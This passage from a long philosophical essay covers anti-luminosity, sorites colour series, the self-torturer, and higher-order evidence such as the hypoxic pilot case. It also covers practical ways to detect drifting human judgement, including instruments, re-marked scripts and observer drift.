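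Berker answers with an invented unit of felt cold, the *freezon*. The woman goes from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in proportion, from 1 to 0. Suppose that feeling cold means more than 30 freezons and that belief requires confidence above 0.8. She then drops below both thresholds at the same instant, so she believes that she feels cold exactly when she does. Berker thinks nobody could ask for more reliable beliefs, yet by Williamson's standard, just before that instant, she does not know that she feels cold. Berker compares her to a warning light that turns red above a set temperature, which people can rely on even though no real light changes colour in an instant.

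Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, defends both versions. For the first, she assumes that human psychology disposes people who believe something in one situation to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. So even if the woman happens to stop believing at the right millisecond, she could easily have gone on believing while feeling just as she does then. That makes her last true belief unsafe, without implying that she goes on believing until noon.

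This argument fails if people can't have a feeling without believing they have it, or believe they have it without having it, so Srinivasan also defends the version about confidence. She imagines Henrietta, who watches a glass drain and believes that it is at least half empty exactly when it is. Henrietta believes something when she is at least 80 per cent confident of it. Just before the halfway point, she is 79 per cent confident that the glass is at least half empty, which is false. If she had to make several decisions at that moment, she would probably act on the false claim in some of them. Srinivasan concludes that Henrietta still doesn't know the glass is at least half empty when it reaches the halfway point and her confidence reaches 80 per cent.

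The example shows that a belief can be true every time and still guide action almost no better than the near-belief just before it. Whether such a belief is knowledge depends partly on how much reliability knowledge requires, and Berker's warning light suggests that people often accept less. Srinivasan accepts that a creature could have luminous feelings if its confidence dropped suddenly at the exact moment the cold ended, but she doesn't think people are built that way. She also accepts that someone could defend luminosity by treating knowledge of one's own feelings as a special kind that doesn't have to track anything, but she thinks this would concede much of Williamson's point.

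Even if Williamson is right about knowledge, the woman may have good reason to believe that she feels cold right up to the boundary. Berker points out that people can be justified in believing something false, so justification can't require the same margin for error. De Rizzo (2025) makes a related point about people's awareness of their own beliefs in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*. He argues that the margin-for-error argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge but doesn't simply carry over to belief.

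### How much of the morning is lost

Williamson's proof requires only one millisecond out of 21.6 million in which the woman doesn't know her own condition. How long she lacks this knowledge depends on the size of her margin, and Berker's units make the duration easy to calculate.

She warms by 100 freezons in six hours and stops feeling cold at 30 freezons, 72 minutes after dawn. If her judgements are reliable only to within 2 freezons, then for about the last 7 of those minutes, while she warms from 28 to 30 freezons, she still feels cold but can't know it. She can know it for the other 65 minutes. If the same change took ten years, she would feel cold for two years and be unable to know it for about the last ten weeks.

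For a similar period after the boundary, she can't know that she has stopped feeling cold. *Anti-luminosity* rejects Williamson's argument but still refutes the claim that people always know whether they feel cold. If they did, the woman would have to go from knowing that she feels cold to knowing that she doesn't, with no period of uncertainty in between.

She can still know at noon that she is much warmer than she was at dawn, if she remembers the dawn well or has some other way to compare. The two states are 100 freezons apart, which is 50 times her margin. Even with a good comparison, she can't know that she has warmed at all until the change exceeds about 2 freezons, which takes only the first 7 minutes.

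If she instead compares each minute only with the one before, she is looking for a difference of less than 0.3 freezons and may never find one. Her margin is the same in both cases, so most of the difference in what she notices comes from the baseline. Williamson's argument therefore can't explain why people miss large changes, such as a colour fading from blue to yellow. It shows only that even a careful person with a good baseline won't know their own condition near a boundary. This fits Williamson's remark, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare reading sheet, that "much is in fact accessible to our knowledge".

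### Patches that look alike

Poincaré said his three weights really differed, but the senses were too coarse to register the difference. It is less clear how this explanation applies to the way things look. In an imagined row of coloured patches from red to yellow, each patch looks the same as the next. If two patches look the same and one looks red, the other should look red too. By this reasoning, the yellow patch at the end of the row should also look red.

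Many philosophers responded that patch A can look the same as patch B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different. In 2001 Delia Graff Fara argued that this never happens, and that experience gives no good evidence that it does. On her view, if the first and last patches look different, some neighbouring pair must look different too, whether or not the viewer notices.

She thought people had misunderstood what it means to have limited powers of discrimination. A bathroom scale that reads to the nearest 100 grams illustrates the mistake. Adding 20 grams usually leaves the display unchanged, but going from 70.04 to 70.06 kilograms changes it from 70.0 to 70.1. The scale's coarseness therefore doesn't mean that a 20-gram step never changes the display. Nor does it stop sameness of reading from carrying over. If one weight gives the same reading as a second, and the second gives the same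 reading as a third, then the first and third give the same reading too. Similarly, people often miss a small colour difference, but this doesn't show that every small difference leaves the patches looking the same.

If Graff Fara is right, two patches can look different to someone who can't tell that they do. This fits well with Williamson's conclusion that people don't always know how things seem to them. It also means that someone who looks at two neighbouring patches and reports "no difference" has only failed to find one, so the report is weaker evidence than it sounds that the patches look the same to them.

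How a patch looks may also depend on what the viewer has just seen or is comparing it with. In that case the middle patch may look one way next to the redder patch and another way next to the yellower one, and the three comparisons don't form a chain.

### Judging a series in both directions

If people judge each patch by the last one, they should be slow to change their answer. They should call the middle patches green when moving from green to blue, and blue when moving the other way. Scientists call this lag *hysteresis*.

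University of Toronto Mississauga's *Out of the blue* describes an experiment that the philosopher Diana Raffman ran with two psychologists. People saw patches that progressed from clear blue to clear green and classified each as blue, green or borderline. The researchers found hysteresis, meaning that people tended to keep a classification once they had adopted it.

Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for the same lag with squares that ranged from green to blue and from yellow to orange. They found the opposite. People switched from the starting colour sooner than expected, both when choosing between two colour names and when answering yes or no about one.

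With 15 patches numbered from green to blue, the two patterns might look like this:

| Pattern | Going from green to blue, people first say "blue" at | Going from blue to green, people first say "green" at | Patches 7 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Patch 10 | Patch 6 | Keep the starting colour's name |
| Early switch | Patch 7 | Patch 9 | Already have the other colour's name |

Some philosophers had expected people to switch late. In 1981 Hans Kamp compared viewers who see a whole series at once with viewers who see one patch at a time, and cautiously predicted that the second group would go on saying "green" for longer. Égré and colleagues did not test people with the whole series in view, so they couldn't compare Kamp's two situations directly. But their participants saw the patches in order and still switched early.

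They explain the early switch by distinguishing strict from tolerant uses of a colour word. The strict use of "green" covers only clear cases, while the tolerant use also covers borderline ones. A patch on the border between green and blue is therefore both colours in the tolerant sense and neither in the strict sense. People who start from green seem to use "green" more strictly as they approach the border.

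The early switch did not appear when people matched colours, which suggests that it comes from how they use the words and not from how the patches look. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because it rests on finding no effect in one task. Raffman has also reported both lag and early switching in people's use of vague words, so neither is a general rule.

The results are still evidence that people judging a gradual series don't always lag behind it. A person can say "not green any more" early if she compares the patch with a clear green she remembers from the start. This would be one way to avoid a trailing baseline, though it is unclear whether people did it in these experiments. Order effects also make a single report hard to interpret, since the same person may name the same patch differently when the series is moving away from green than when it is returning.

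### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony), and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back.

Each week he seems to have good reason to advance, because he gets the money and can't feel the added pain. After about 19 years he has $10 million and would gladly return it all to be free of the pain.

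A moving baseline doesn't explain the self-torturer's problem. At the start of every week, Quinn lets him try all the settings before the dial returns to its place, so in the first week he can compare 0 with 1,000 and learn exactly how bad the end will be. His preferences don't change either, unlike Gandhi's in the pill story. He prefers every setting to the one before it, yet he prefers the first to the last. Quinn concluded that a rational person might have to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step would always seem better.

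Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in 1997 that Quinn had inferred too quickly from "he can't feel the difference" that "there is no difference in how much it hurts". One comparison between neighbouring settings may miss a difference that other comparisons reveal.

An indirect comparison can reveal a difference between two settings that feel the same side by side. Suppose the man notices a difference only when two settings are at least 20 apart. He can't tell 500 from 501 directly, but when he compares each with 481, he notices that 501 is worse and doesn't notice that 500 is. The two settings therefore affect him differently.

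His threshold won't be that sharp, so he may have to repeat the comparison. Asked which of two neighbouring settings hurts more, he might pick the higher one 51 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. He would need roughly 10,000 comparisons to distinguish that from chance, which would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each. For settings ten apart, he might be right 60 per cent of the time and need about 100 comparisons.

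A defender of Quinn could object that such results only show differences in what the man says, not in what he feels. But if no step made the pain any worse, the last setting would hurt no more than the first. Suppose pain can be measured in money, and avoiding the final agony is worth more than $10 million to him. Then the average step costs him more than the $10,000 he gets for it, even though he can't feel any single step.

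Some people won't accept that pain adds up so neatly, but the man doesn't need to assume it does. He can use his weekly trials to compare settings 50 steps apart. Fifty steps earn him $500,000, and if he can feel the increase in pain, he can decide whether the money is worth it. He can then find a group of 50 steps that he should refuse, even if he can't tell which single step is one too many.

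## What should someone believe who suspects that their judgement is compromised?

Quinn's self-torturer can rely on his comparisons, because nothing has damaged his ability to make them. A doctor at the end of a double shift can't assume that her judgement is still good, and she has to use that same judgement to check it.

### Checking a faculty with itself

Suppose someone wants to show that her senses are reliable. The simplest argument, which Alston describes in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), is a track record: she has formed many beliefs by looking, and 97 per cent of them were true, so looking is reliable. But somebody has to look to check whether there really was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, so the argument relies on the sense it is meant to support. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

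Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly basic, though he says he hasn't proved it.

Alston calls the track-record argument *epistemically circular* because the person relies on its conclusion in practice when she accepts its premises, even though the conclusion is not one of them. He argues that it can still give her a good reason to believe the conclusion, if she can be justified in believing what she sees without first proving that her eyes work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, many current theories of knowledge allow this. But the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts her senses, since she would reject the premises too. Someone who suspects her own judgement is in much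 the same position.

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case that makes this permission look too generous. Titelbaum retells it in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne reads her car's fuel gauge every day and has never checked whether it works. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After ten days she has counted ten successes out of ten, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Because the gauge does work, a theory on which every reliably formed belief is justified seems to imply that each of her steps is justified. Vogel used the case against such theories.

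Roxanne's gauge could not have failed her test. A gauge stuck at half full would also have scored ten out of ten. Titelbaum calls an investigation of this kind "no-lose".

Some circular checks can reveal errors, though. If a bookkeeper adds up a column twice and slips once, the totals will usually differ, even though she used the same arithmetic both times. But if she believes that seven eights are 54, both totals will contain the same mistake. Repeating a check with the same faculty can therefore reveal errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that stay the same. It is unlikely to catch a slow drift, which hardly varies from one attempt to the next.

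In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who keeps a diary of a private sensation and writes "S" whenever he has it. He can judge whether today's sensation is the same only by his impression of what S was like. Wittgenstein objects that this leaves no difference between being right and seeming right. A few remarks later, he compares checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its report is true.

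A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that all checking ends with somebody recognising something, even when they look up a train in a printed timetable. Many later readers think Ayer missed the point, because Wittgenstein was asking what could give the diarist's sign "S" a meaning, not whether the diarist had a good memory. Wittgenstein's newspaper comparison is useful for self-monitoring either way. A second copy of the paper can reveal a smudge on the first, but not a mistake by the reporter, because both copies carry the same report.

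### The pilot's fuel

In Elga's version of the hypoxic pilot case (*Lucky to be rational*, 2008), the pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, so her reasoning may be impaired. In Christensen's version (*Rational Reflection*, 2010), the altimeter reads 10,825 feet (about 3,300 metres) and the pilot has just turned towards an airstrip 50 miles beyond her original destination. The danger at such heights is realistic: the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reported that pilots with too little oxygen made more procedural errors at 10,000 feet, while their own ratings showed only limited signs of an effect.

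Elga and Christensen agree that the pilot should become much less confident, even if she is not hypoxic and her calculation was perfect. Elga argues that she now has evidence that she broke her own standards for calculating. He also assumes, for simplicity, that hypoxia doesn't affect how she reasons about hypoxia. A real pilot can't count on that, because hypoxia can cause euphoria.

The altimeter reading is higher-order evidence, and it is unusual as evidence about fuel. It gives no information about the tank, and it matters only to the pilot. A friend on the ground who has the same figures and knows the altitude can go on believing that the fuel will last. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) makes this second point about a similar case.

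Christensen describes someone who solves an easy logic puzzle and then learns that her coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong while they feel normal. Her answer still follows from the premises with certainty, but it would be foolish to bet heavily on it. Some people told Christensen that her confidence should be no more than 20 per cent, some that it should not fall at all, and others gave answers in between.

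### Treating yourself as an instrument

One answer is that their confidence in a judgement should match how reliable they expect that judgement to be, a view Schoenfield (2015) calls *calibrationism* in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* compares it to treating ourselves as measuring instruments, and Roger White discussed it in 2009 using the example of thermometers.

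In a version of the pilot case in Ye, in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, hypoxic pilots reach the right conclusion only half the time. A pilot who knows she is hypoxic should then be 50 per cent confident that she has enough fuel. Suppose instead that she has a 30 per cent chance of being hypoxic, and that pilots with enough oxygen are right 95 per cent of the time. Her expected reliability is

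0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.815.

One objection is that this view ignores how well she reasoned. Suppose two pilots have the same figures, which show that they have enough fuel. One calculates correctly, but the other makes a mistake and concludes that her fuel will run out. If both have an expected reliability of 0.815, then on this view the first should be 81.5 per cent confident that she will arrive, and the second should be equally confident that she will run out, even though her figures show the opposite.

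Schoenfield argues that neither version of calibrationism is satisfactory. The first has each pilot start from the conclusion she reached, so a blunder counts for as much as a sound calculation. The second has her start from what the figures really support. On that version the careless pilot should be 81.5 per cent confident of arriving, but she could find that out only by doing the calculation properly. A defender can accept the first version and say that the careless pilot went wrong earlier, in her calculation. That seems reasonable for a view about handling doubt, since no such view could correct a mistake that the pilot can't see.

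A more technical objection is that calibrationism conflicts with the standard Bayesian account of learning. On that account, your confidence in a claim after learning something should equal the confidence you had in it beforehand, on the supposition that what you learned was true. Christensen imagines a scientist who will see an experimental result on Monday. On Sunday, she thinks a certain result would strongly support her theory even if somebody drugs her breakfast in the meantime, because the drug has no effect on the experiment. But if she gets that result on Monday and learns that she has been drugged, she should no longer trust her judgement that it supports the theory.

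Defenders have two replies. The first is that on Monday the scientist also learns that it is now Monday, and so that she is drugged now. The standard account was not built to handle information about who one is or what time it is, and a fuller account may remove the conflict. The second is that the best plan to carry out may differ from the best plan to make. No plan beats "believe what the results support" if she carries it out perfectly. But a drugged scientist won't, so it may be better to plan to discount whatever she concludes while drugged.

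### Standing by good reasoning

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued in 2014 that evidence of one's own failings does not generally cancel the support that good reasoning provides. On her view, a pilot who has seen that the figures show enough fuel still has that support after reading the altimeter, because the reading doesn't change the figures.

This would be dangerous advice. If it is rational for the pilot to be sure about the fuel, it seems rational for her to fly on, and pilots who ignore the risk of hypoxia will sometimes crash. Christensen adds that the puzzle-solver could reason that the drug makes people give wrong answers, but her answer is right, so she must be immune. He imagines her watching videos of drugged people who say the same about their own absurd answers. Her reasoning resembles Roxanne's, because she would use her answer as evidence that the faculty that produced it is reliable.

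Lasonen-Aarnio's reply separates a belief from the habit behind it. A pilot who ignores the altimeter may believe what her evidence supports, but her habit is bad because she would also have ignored the altimeter if she had got the sum wrong. Others can therefore criticise her without denying that the figures support her conclusion. But this isn't much help to the pilot herself, because whether she should trust the sum depends on whether she did it correctly.

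People may sometimes reasonably keep a degree of confidence that they think is probably wrong. In an example from Christensen, Chloe looks at an unmarked clock with a single hand, which jumps from minute to minute. The hand is at minute 21, and what she sees justifies a confidence of 0.3 in minute 21, 0.2 in each of its neighbours, 0.1 in minutes 19 and 23, and a little in positions further away. Chloe also knows how this pattern would move with the hand. If the hand were at 20, for example, she should have only 0.2 confidence in 21.

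She thinks that the hand is probably somewhere other than 21, so she thinks that 0.3 is probably too high. The level of confidence that she expects to be justified is about

0.3 × 0.3 + 2 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 2 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.19.

If she lowers her confidence to 0.19, though, it will no longer match what she sees. Christensen treats this as a puzzle with several possible solutions. *Epistemic akrasia* is believing something while also believing that your evidence doesn't support it. *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) argues that this can be rational.

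Chloe's case probably doesn't excuse the pilot. Chloe knows that 0.3 is the right confidence exactly when the hand is at 21, so doubting whether her confidence is right is the same as doubting whether the hand is at 21. The pilot's oxygen and fuel aren't linked in this way.

### Two ideals that conflict

Christensen thinks both sides are partly right. People should believe what logic and their evidence support and take evidence of their own failings seriously, but after drinking the coffee the puzzle-solver can't fully do both. She should set her reasoning aside, at least to some extent, which Christensen calls *bracketing*. This is her best response, but it leaves her doubting something that follows from premises she accepts. He describes such evidence of one's own failings as "rationally toxic".

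Christensen thinks she can fall short in some way even if lowering her confidence is the best response. One might object that a single rule could give the best response to every possible body of evidence, and that someone who followed it would have no failing. Christensen replies that in ethics, keeping a promise can conflict with relieving suffering, and a list of the best action in every situation would not show that promises don't matter.

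This view and calibrationism give the pilot similar advice. They disagree about whether she loses something by following it, but that disagreement matters more for a theory of rationality than for the pilot.

### What feeling fine is worth

To follow that advice, the pilot needs to estimate how likely she is to be impaired. If she feels well, she can use Bayes' theorem to calculate exactly how much that should reassure her, provided she knows how often impaired and unimpaired people feel well.

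Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of every 1,000 people in her situation are impaired. If 90 per cent of the impaired feel fine, that makes 270 people. If 95 per cent of the unimpaired do, that makes 665. Of the 935 people who feel fine, 270 are impaired, so

P(impaired, given that she feels fine) = 270 / 935 = 0.29.

Her chance of being impaired was 0.30 before she considered how she felt, so the feeling has told her almost nothing. Now suppose that somebody else gives her a short reasoning test, which 20 per cent of impaired people and 90 per cent of unimpaired people pass:

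| What she learns | How common it is among the impaired | How common it is among the unimpaired | Chance of impairment, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She feels fine | 90% | 95% | 0.29 |
| She feels unwell | 10% | 5% | 0.46 |
| She passes the test | 20% | 90% | 0.09 |
| She fails the test | 80% | 10% | 0.77 |

If she starts out 81.5 per cent confident about the fuel, feeling fine raises this to 82 per cent and passing the test raises it to 91.

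A feeling is evidence about impairment only if impairment changes how often people have it. If 95 per cent of both impaired and unimpaired people felt fine, the chance of impairment would stay at 0.30, however strong the feeling was. If impairment made people more cheerful, so that 99 per cent of the impaired felt fine, feeling fine would raise the chance to 0.31.

Asking herself again doesn't help much either. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as feeling fine, would lower the chance that her judgement is compromised to 0.20. But if she asks herself ten times in a minute, she consults the same feeling each time.

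It also matters who marks the test. Suppose she marks it herself, and three quarters of the impaired people who fail mistake their result for a pass. Then 80 per cent of impaired people will believe they passed, and her believing that she passed lowers the chance that she is impaired only to 0.28.

### When no altimeter gives a warning

The pilot and the puzzle-solver each learn something at a particular moment that gives them reason to doubt themselves, but a person whose judgement declines slowly may never have such a moment.

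Suppose that on any given day there is one chance in a thousand that a lasting impairment begins. Someone who asks each morning whether anything has gone wrong since yesterday can reasonably ignore the possibility. But over a year without any independent check, the chance that it has begun at some point is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ = 0.31,

about as high as the pilot's. The question "since when?" therefore matters as much here as the choice of baseline does for a bearing monitor. She should count from the last time she had good evidence that she was well, and a year of feeling fine does not count for much if she would have felt fine anyway.

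To follow calibrationism, a person also needs an estimate of her own reliability, which she may have formed during the period of decline. Suppose a doctor used to misdiagnose 10 patients in every 100 and noticed nine of those mistakes when she reread her notes. Ten years later she misdiagnoses 18 in every 100 and still notices only nine. She therefore estimates her accuracy at 91 per cent in both periods, although it has fallen from 90 to 82 per cent. If she matches her confidence to her estimate, as calibrationism advises, she is still overconfident.

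Someone who suspects that her judgement has drifted may not know in which direction. Christensen shows why this matters with two people who are both 70 per cent confident that the next American president will be a Democrat. Ava doubts that 70 is exactly right but has no idea whether it is too high or too low, so she can reasonably keep it. Brayden, a Republican, learns that he nearly always overestimates the chance of things he dislikes, so he should lower his estimate. Someone who has slept badly for a month and knows that sleep loss usually makes people less accurate is in Brayden's position. Someone who only suspects that her idea of "blue" or "unethical" has moved is more like Ava, because Levari's participants widened or narrowed their categories depending on what they had been seeing.

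It isn't obvious that someone whose standards have shifted has a reason to doubt them. Elga imagines a scholar who chose between Harvard and Oxford by tossing a coin, and who now holds the view popular at Oxford about a disputed question. If both universities teach the same standards, and students everywhere are too easily impressed by their own professors, he has probably broken his own standards and should be less confident. But if the universities teach different standards and he applies Oxford's perfectly, Elga thinks the coin toss gives him no special reason for doubt, and he may simply have been lucky in which standards he learned.

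By this reasoning, a teacher who has slowly become stricter needn't lower her confidence in her marks just because she used to mark differently, since she may have learned something. She does have reason to lower it if she also thinks that essays from different years should meet the same standard, or if the change came from something she regards as distorting, such as exhaustion. But she may not know whether learning or distortion caused the change, and a person who has changed for the worse can sincerely believe that she has grown wiser.

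### Does the doubt ever stop?

If the pilot should doubt her calculation, perhaps she should also doubt her estimate of how reliable she is, and then her doubts about that estimate. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that repeating such corrections endlessly would destroy every belief. If each round of doubt removed 5 per cent of her remaining confidence, less than 1 per cent of her original confidence would be left after 100 rounds.

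But doubting an estimate doesn't always lower it. Suppose the pilot isn't sure that her reliability is 0.815, and thinks that 0.75 and 0.88 are equally likely. The average is still 0.815, so her confidence about the fuel stays the same. As with Ava, a doubt that doesn't suggest whether her estimate is too high or too low gives her no reason to change it. Near certainty, doubt usually does favour lower confidence, because a confidence of 99 per cent can be much too high but only slightly too low. Christensen gives this as the reason the altimeter should affect his pilot, who began extremely confident. Her confidence then drops, but she has no reason to keep lowering it at every further round.

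Possibilities that no evidence could rule out pose a more serious threat. Elga contrasts two cases. In one, you learn that somebody tossed a coin while you slept and that, if it landed tails, they put your brain in a vat and fed it the experiences you would have had anyway. You should then seriously wonder whether you are in the vat. In the other, you learn of no coin toss, and a sceptic only points out that life in a vat would look the same.

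The coin provides a known rate, as studies of hypoxia do for the pilot, while the sceptic raises only a possibility. Two weeks of six-hour nights are more like the coin, because experimenters have measured their effect on attention. The worry that "I might be declining in a way that nobody could ever detect" is more like the vat. If a person has good evidence that a hidden impairment affects one person in 100,000, that evidence should lower her confidence by at most about a thousandth of a percentage point.

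A sceptic will ask how she knows the rate. She has to trust her memory of the studies, the people who carried them out and her own arithmetic. Alston accepts that nobody can defend all of these at once. He thinks any particular belief can have good support, but trying to show that every part of that support is justified leads to circular reasoning. He doesn't conclude that the beliefs are unjustified, because a person can be justified in believing something without having shown that she is.

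Schoenfield (2022) doubts that reasoning aimed at truth can distinguish the pilot's case from the sceptic's. People who question a belief can set it aside and ask what their other beliefs recommend. When those beliefs recommend giving it up, people sometimes do so and sometimes knowingly keep it. Schoenfield argues that no rational deliberation aimed at truth settles when they should give it up. If so, philosophers can't give a truth-based reason for yielding to evidence of hypoxia that isn't also a reason for yielding to complete scepticism.

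Elga doesn't claim to have an answer to the sceptic either. But a pilot who sets aside only her fuel calculation can still use an altimeter reading and some medical statistics to work out how much to trust it. If she sets aside everything she believes, she has nothing left to help her work out how much to trust anything, or decide where to land. This practical difference gives her a reason to limit her doubt, though not the kind Schoenfield was looking for.

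When judgement drifts slowly, what someone can still rely on depends on what the suspected cause could have affected. A doctor who thinks exhaustion has damaged her diagnoses since the spring can set those aside and still rely on the ones she wrote down in the winter. It is less safe for her to rely on her memory of how confident she felt in the winter. Christensen imagines a drug that might distort people's memories of their earlier confidence as well as their reasoning. Someone who knows she may have taken it can't use those memories to reassure herself, even if they are accurate.

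## Which checks work when the inner baseline may have moved?

A doctor who no longer trusts her sense of what is normal needs to compare herself with something her decline can't have changed. She could use an instrument, a record from before the trouble began, another person's opinion, or a rule she made while she was well. All four can fail, often because they depend on her more than she realises.

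### Instruments and clocks

A pilot with the leans feels level in a banked aircraft, but the attitude indicator shows the bank. The indicator contains a spinning gyroscope that keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it. The instrument is a useful check because the slow roll that the pilot's inner ear missed has almost no effect on the gyroscope.

Instruments can drift as well. In many light aircraft, a pump driven by the engine supplies the suction that spins the gyroscope in the attitude indicator. If the pump fails, the gyroscope takes several minutes to run down, and the indicator slowly tilts. A pilot in cloud who keeps it level will then bank the aircraft. Instructors therefore teach pilots to compare the indicator with other instruments, especially an electric turn indicator, which doesn't need the pump.

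Sometimes neither of two instruments is a good reference by itself. A gyroscopic heading indicator gives a steady reading but can drift by about three degrees in 15 minutes. A magnetic compass doesn't drift like this, but it swings whenever the aircraft turns or changes speed. Pilots steer by the heading indicator and reset it from the compass about every 15 minutes.

Comparing clocks shows how much a second or third instrument helps. Suppose clocks A and B agree on Monday, and on Friday A is 10 seconds ahead. As with the kilogram and its copies, the difference doesn't show which one changed. Now suppose a clock C also agreed with them on Monday. If B and C still agree on Friday, A has probably gained 10 seconds. Otherwise B and C must both have lost the same amount, which would be a coincidence if their errors are independent.

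Real clocks also vary irregularly. If their errors are independent, the variance of the difference between two clocks is the sum of their own variances. Three clocks make three pairs, so there are enough equations to find each clock's variance:

V(A) = ½ [V(A − B) + V(A − C) − V(B − C)]

If the differences between clocks A and B, A and C, and B and C have variances of 10, 13 and 5, then A has a variance of 9, B of 1 and C of 4, so A is the least steady. But if a cold room slows all three clocks equally, none of the differences changes.

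Robert FitzRoy, the captain of HMS *Beagle*, seems to have met a problem of this kind. He left England in 1831 with 22 chronometers and used them to measure the differences in longitude between successive ports. After the ship had gone round the world, the differences should have added up to exactly 24 hours, but they came to about 33 seconds more, or roughly 15 kilometres at the equator. FitzRoy suspected that magnetism had affected the chronometers. Comparing them with one another wouldn't have revealed an error that they shared, but a full circuit could, because the correct total was already known.

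An outside measurement may also depend on the instrument it is meant to check. In October 1996, an Aeroperú Boeing 757 took off from Lima at night with tape over the openings through which it sensed air pressure. Its altimeters gave false readings, so the crew asked the air traffic controller for their altitude. He read about 9,700 feet from his screen, but the aircraft's own altimeter had sent him that figure by radio. The aircraft was almost touching the sea. A separate alarm that used radio waves reflected from the surface was correctly warning that the aircraft was too low. But the crew had two altitude readings that seemed to agree, and all 70 people on board died.

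### Old scripts, marked again

An exam marker can check whether she has become stricter or more lenient by keeping some scripts from the first week and marking them again later, without looking at the old marks. The scripts haven't changed, so a change in their average mark must come from her. Noldus' *Reliability Analysis*, a guide to software for recording behaviour, likewise recommends that people who code videos keep their first video and its coding, and score the video again every six months or so.

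Re-marking a single script is not much use, because marks vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the scripts are out of 40 and the difference between two markings of the same script has a standard deviation of 3 marks. With n scripts, the standard error of the average difference is

3 / √n,

which is 0.5 for 36 scripts. A shift of one mark would then stand out fairly well. The marker has to keep using the scripts from the first week, though, because re-marking last week's would give her a trailing baseline.

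Marking standards move, but not always in one direction. Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied 16 people who marked children's writing for seven days. Ten were reliably stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Leckie and Baird (2011) found no reliable drift in the average severity of markers of a national English test, although individual markers were unstable. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015) analysed nearly two years of ratings of American teachers' lessons. The raters' severity changed most in their first days but kept changing afterwards, and the differences between raters grew.

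People have stayed consistent for longer in other work. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* reports hardly any variation in how volleyball matches were coded over nine months. It also cites an earlier study in which the coding of athletes' behaviour drifted within a week.

Even when the record is good, the wrong statistic can hide a drift. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports on 315 practitioners who rated how well children were functioning. Their total scores correlated with an agreed standard at 0.990 after training, 0.989 a year later, and 0.986 after three years, when 193 of them were tested. They were therefore still putting the cases in nearly the right order. But if every practitioner had begun to rate every child 10 points worse, the correlations would have stayed the same. To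 detect a change in severity, one has to look at the average difference between the ratings and the standard.

People also behave differently when they know which work somebody will check. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to code the behaviour of mothers and children on video. The students' agreement with the experimenters' prepared codings fell from 81 per cent on the last day of training to 65 per cent the next day, when they believed they were collecting real data. It fell in all three groups: students who expected no further checks, students who expected announced checks, and students who knew that somebody would later check a random fifth of their sheets. Those with announced checks did better on the days of the checks than before or after them.

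The fall happened overnight and then levelled off, although it is often called observer drift. In Reid's *Reliability assessment of observation data* (1970), which used a more complicated code, agreement fell by 25 percentage points on the first day observers thought nobody could check them. In either study, testing the observers only on announced days would mislead a researcher. Exam boards in England avoid this problem by mixing new scripts with ones that senior examiners have already marked, so the marker doesn't know which is which.

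Someone who keeps her own old work can do much the same, but she will catch only changes that affect the kind of work she kept. For example, a marker whose sample contains no very unusual answers won't notice if she has become harsher on them.

### Observers who drift together

Another judge helps if that judge's standard hasn't moved in the same way. Several experiments showed that agreement between two observers was a poor sign that their data were good, although psychologists studying behaviour in classrooms and homes in the 1970s often relied on it.

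*The effects of feedback on observer reliability* reports an experiment in which pairs of observers received different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Agreement within the pair | Agreement with the prepared standard |
|---|---|---|
| On both kinds of agreement | Rose | Rose |
| Only on agreement within the pair | Rose | Fell |
| None | Fell | Fell |

In the middle row, which is the important one, observers who were told only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more but applied the code less accurately.

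For example, suppose a tape contains 25 disruptions. At first one observer counts 20 and the other 30. After weeks of comparing notes, both count 18. Their disagreement has fallen from 10 to zero, but their average, which was correct at first, is now 7 too low.

*A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wildman's master's thesis from the 1970s, found a similar effect among 16 students who coded disruptive behaviour in a nursery school. The students worked in pairs. One trainer taught four pairs, and the other four taught themselves from the written code. Observers agreed with their own partner 70 per cent of the time and with members of other pairs 62 per cent of the time. Overall agreement was 66 per cent in both groups, yet the self-taught pairs recorded reliably fewer disruptions from the same tapes. Agreement alone would not have shown that the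 two groups were using the code differently.

If one pair of observers watches a class before a new teaching method begins and another pair watches it afterwards, a difference between the pairs will look like an effect of the method. Kent, Kanowitz and colleagues (1977) had three groups of four observers code tapes for 22 days, and confirmed that measured agreement was higher when calculated within a group than between groups. It was also higher when the observers knew who was checking them and when, and when nobody was there to stop them cheating.

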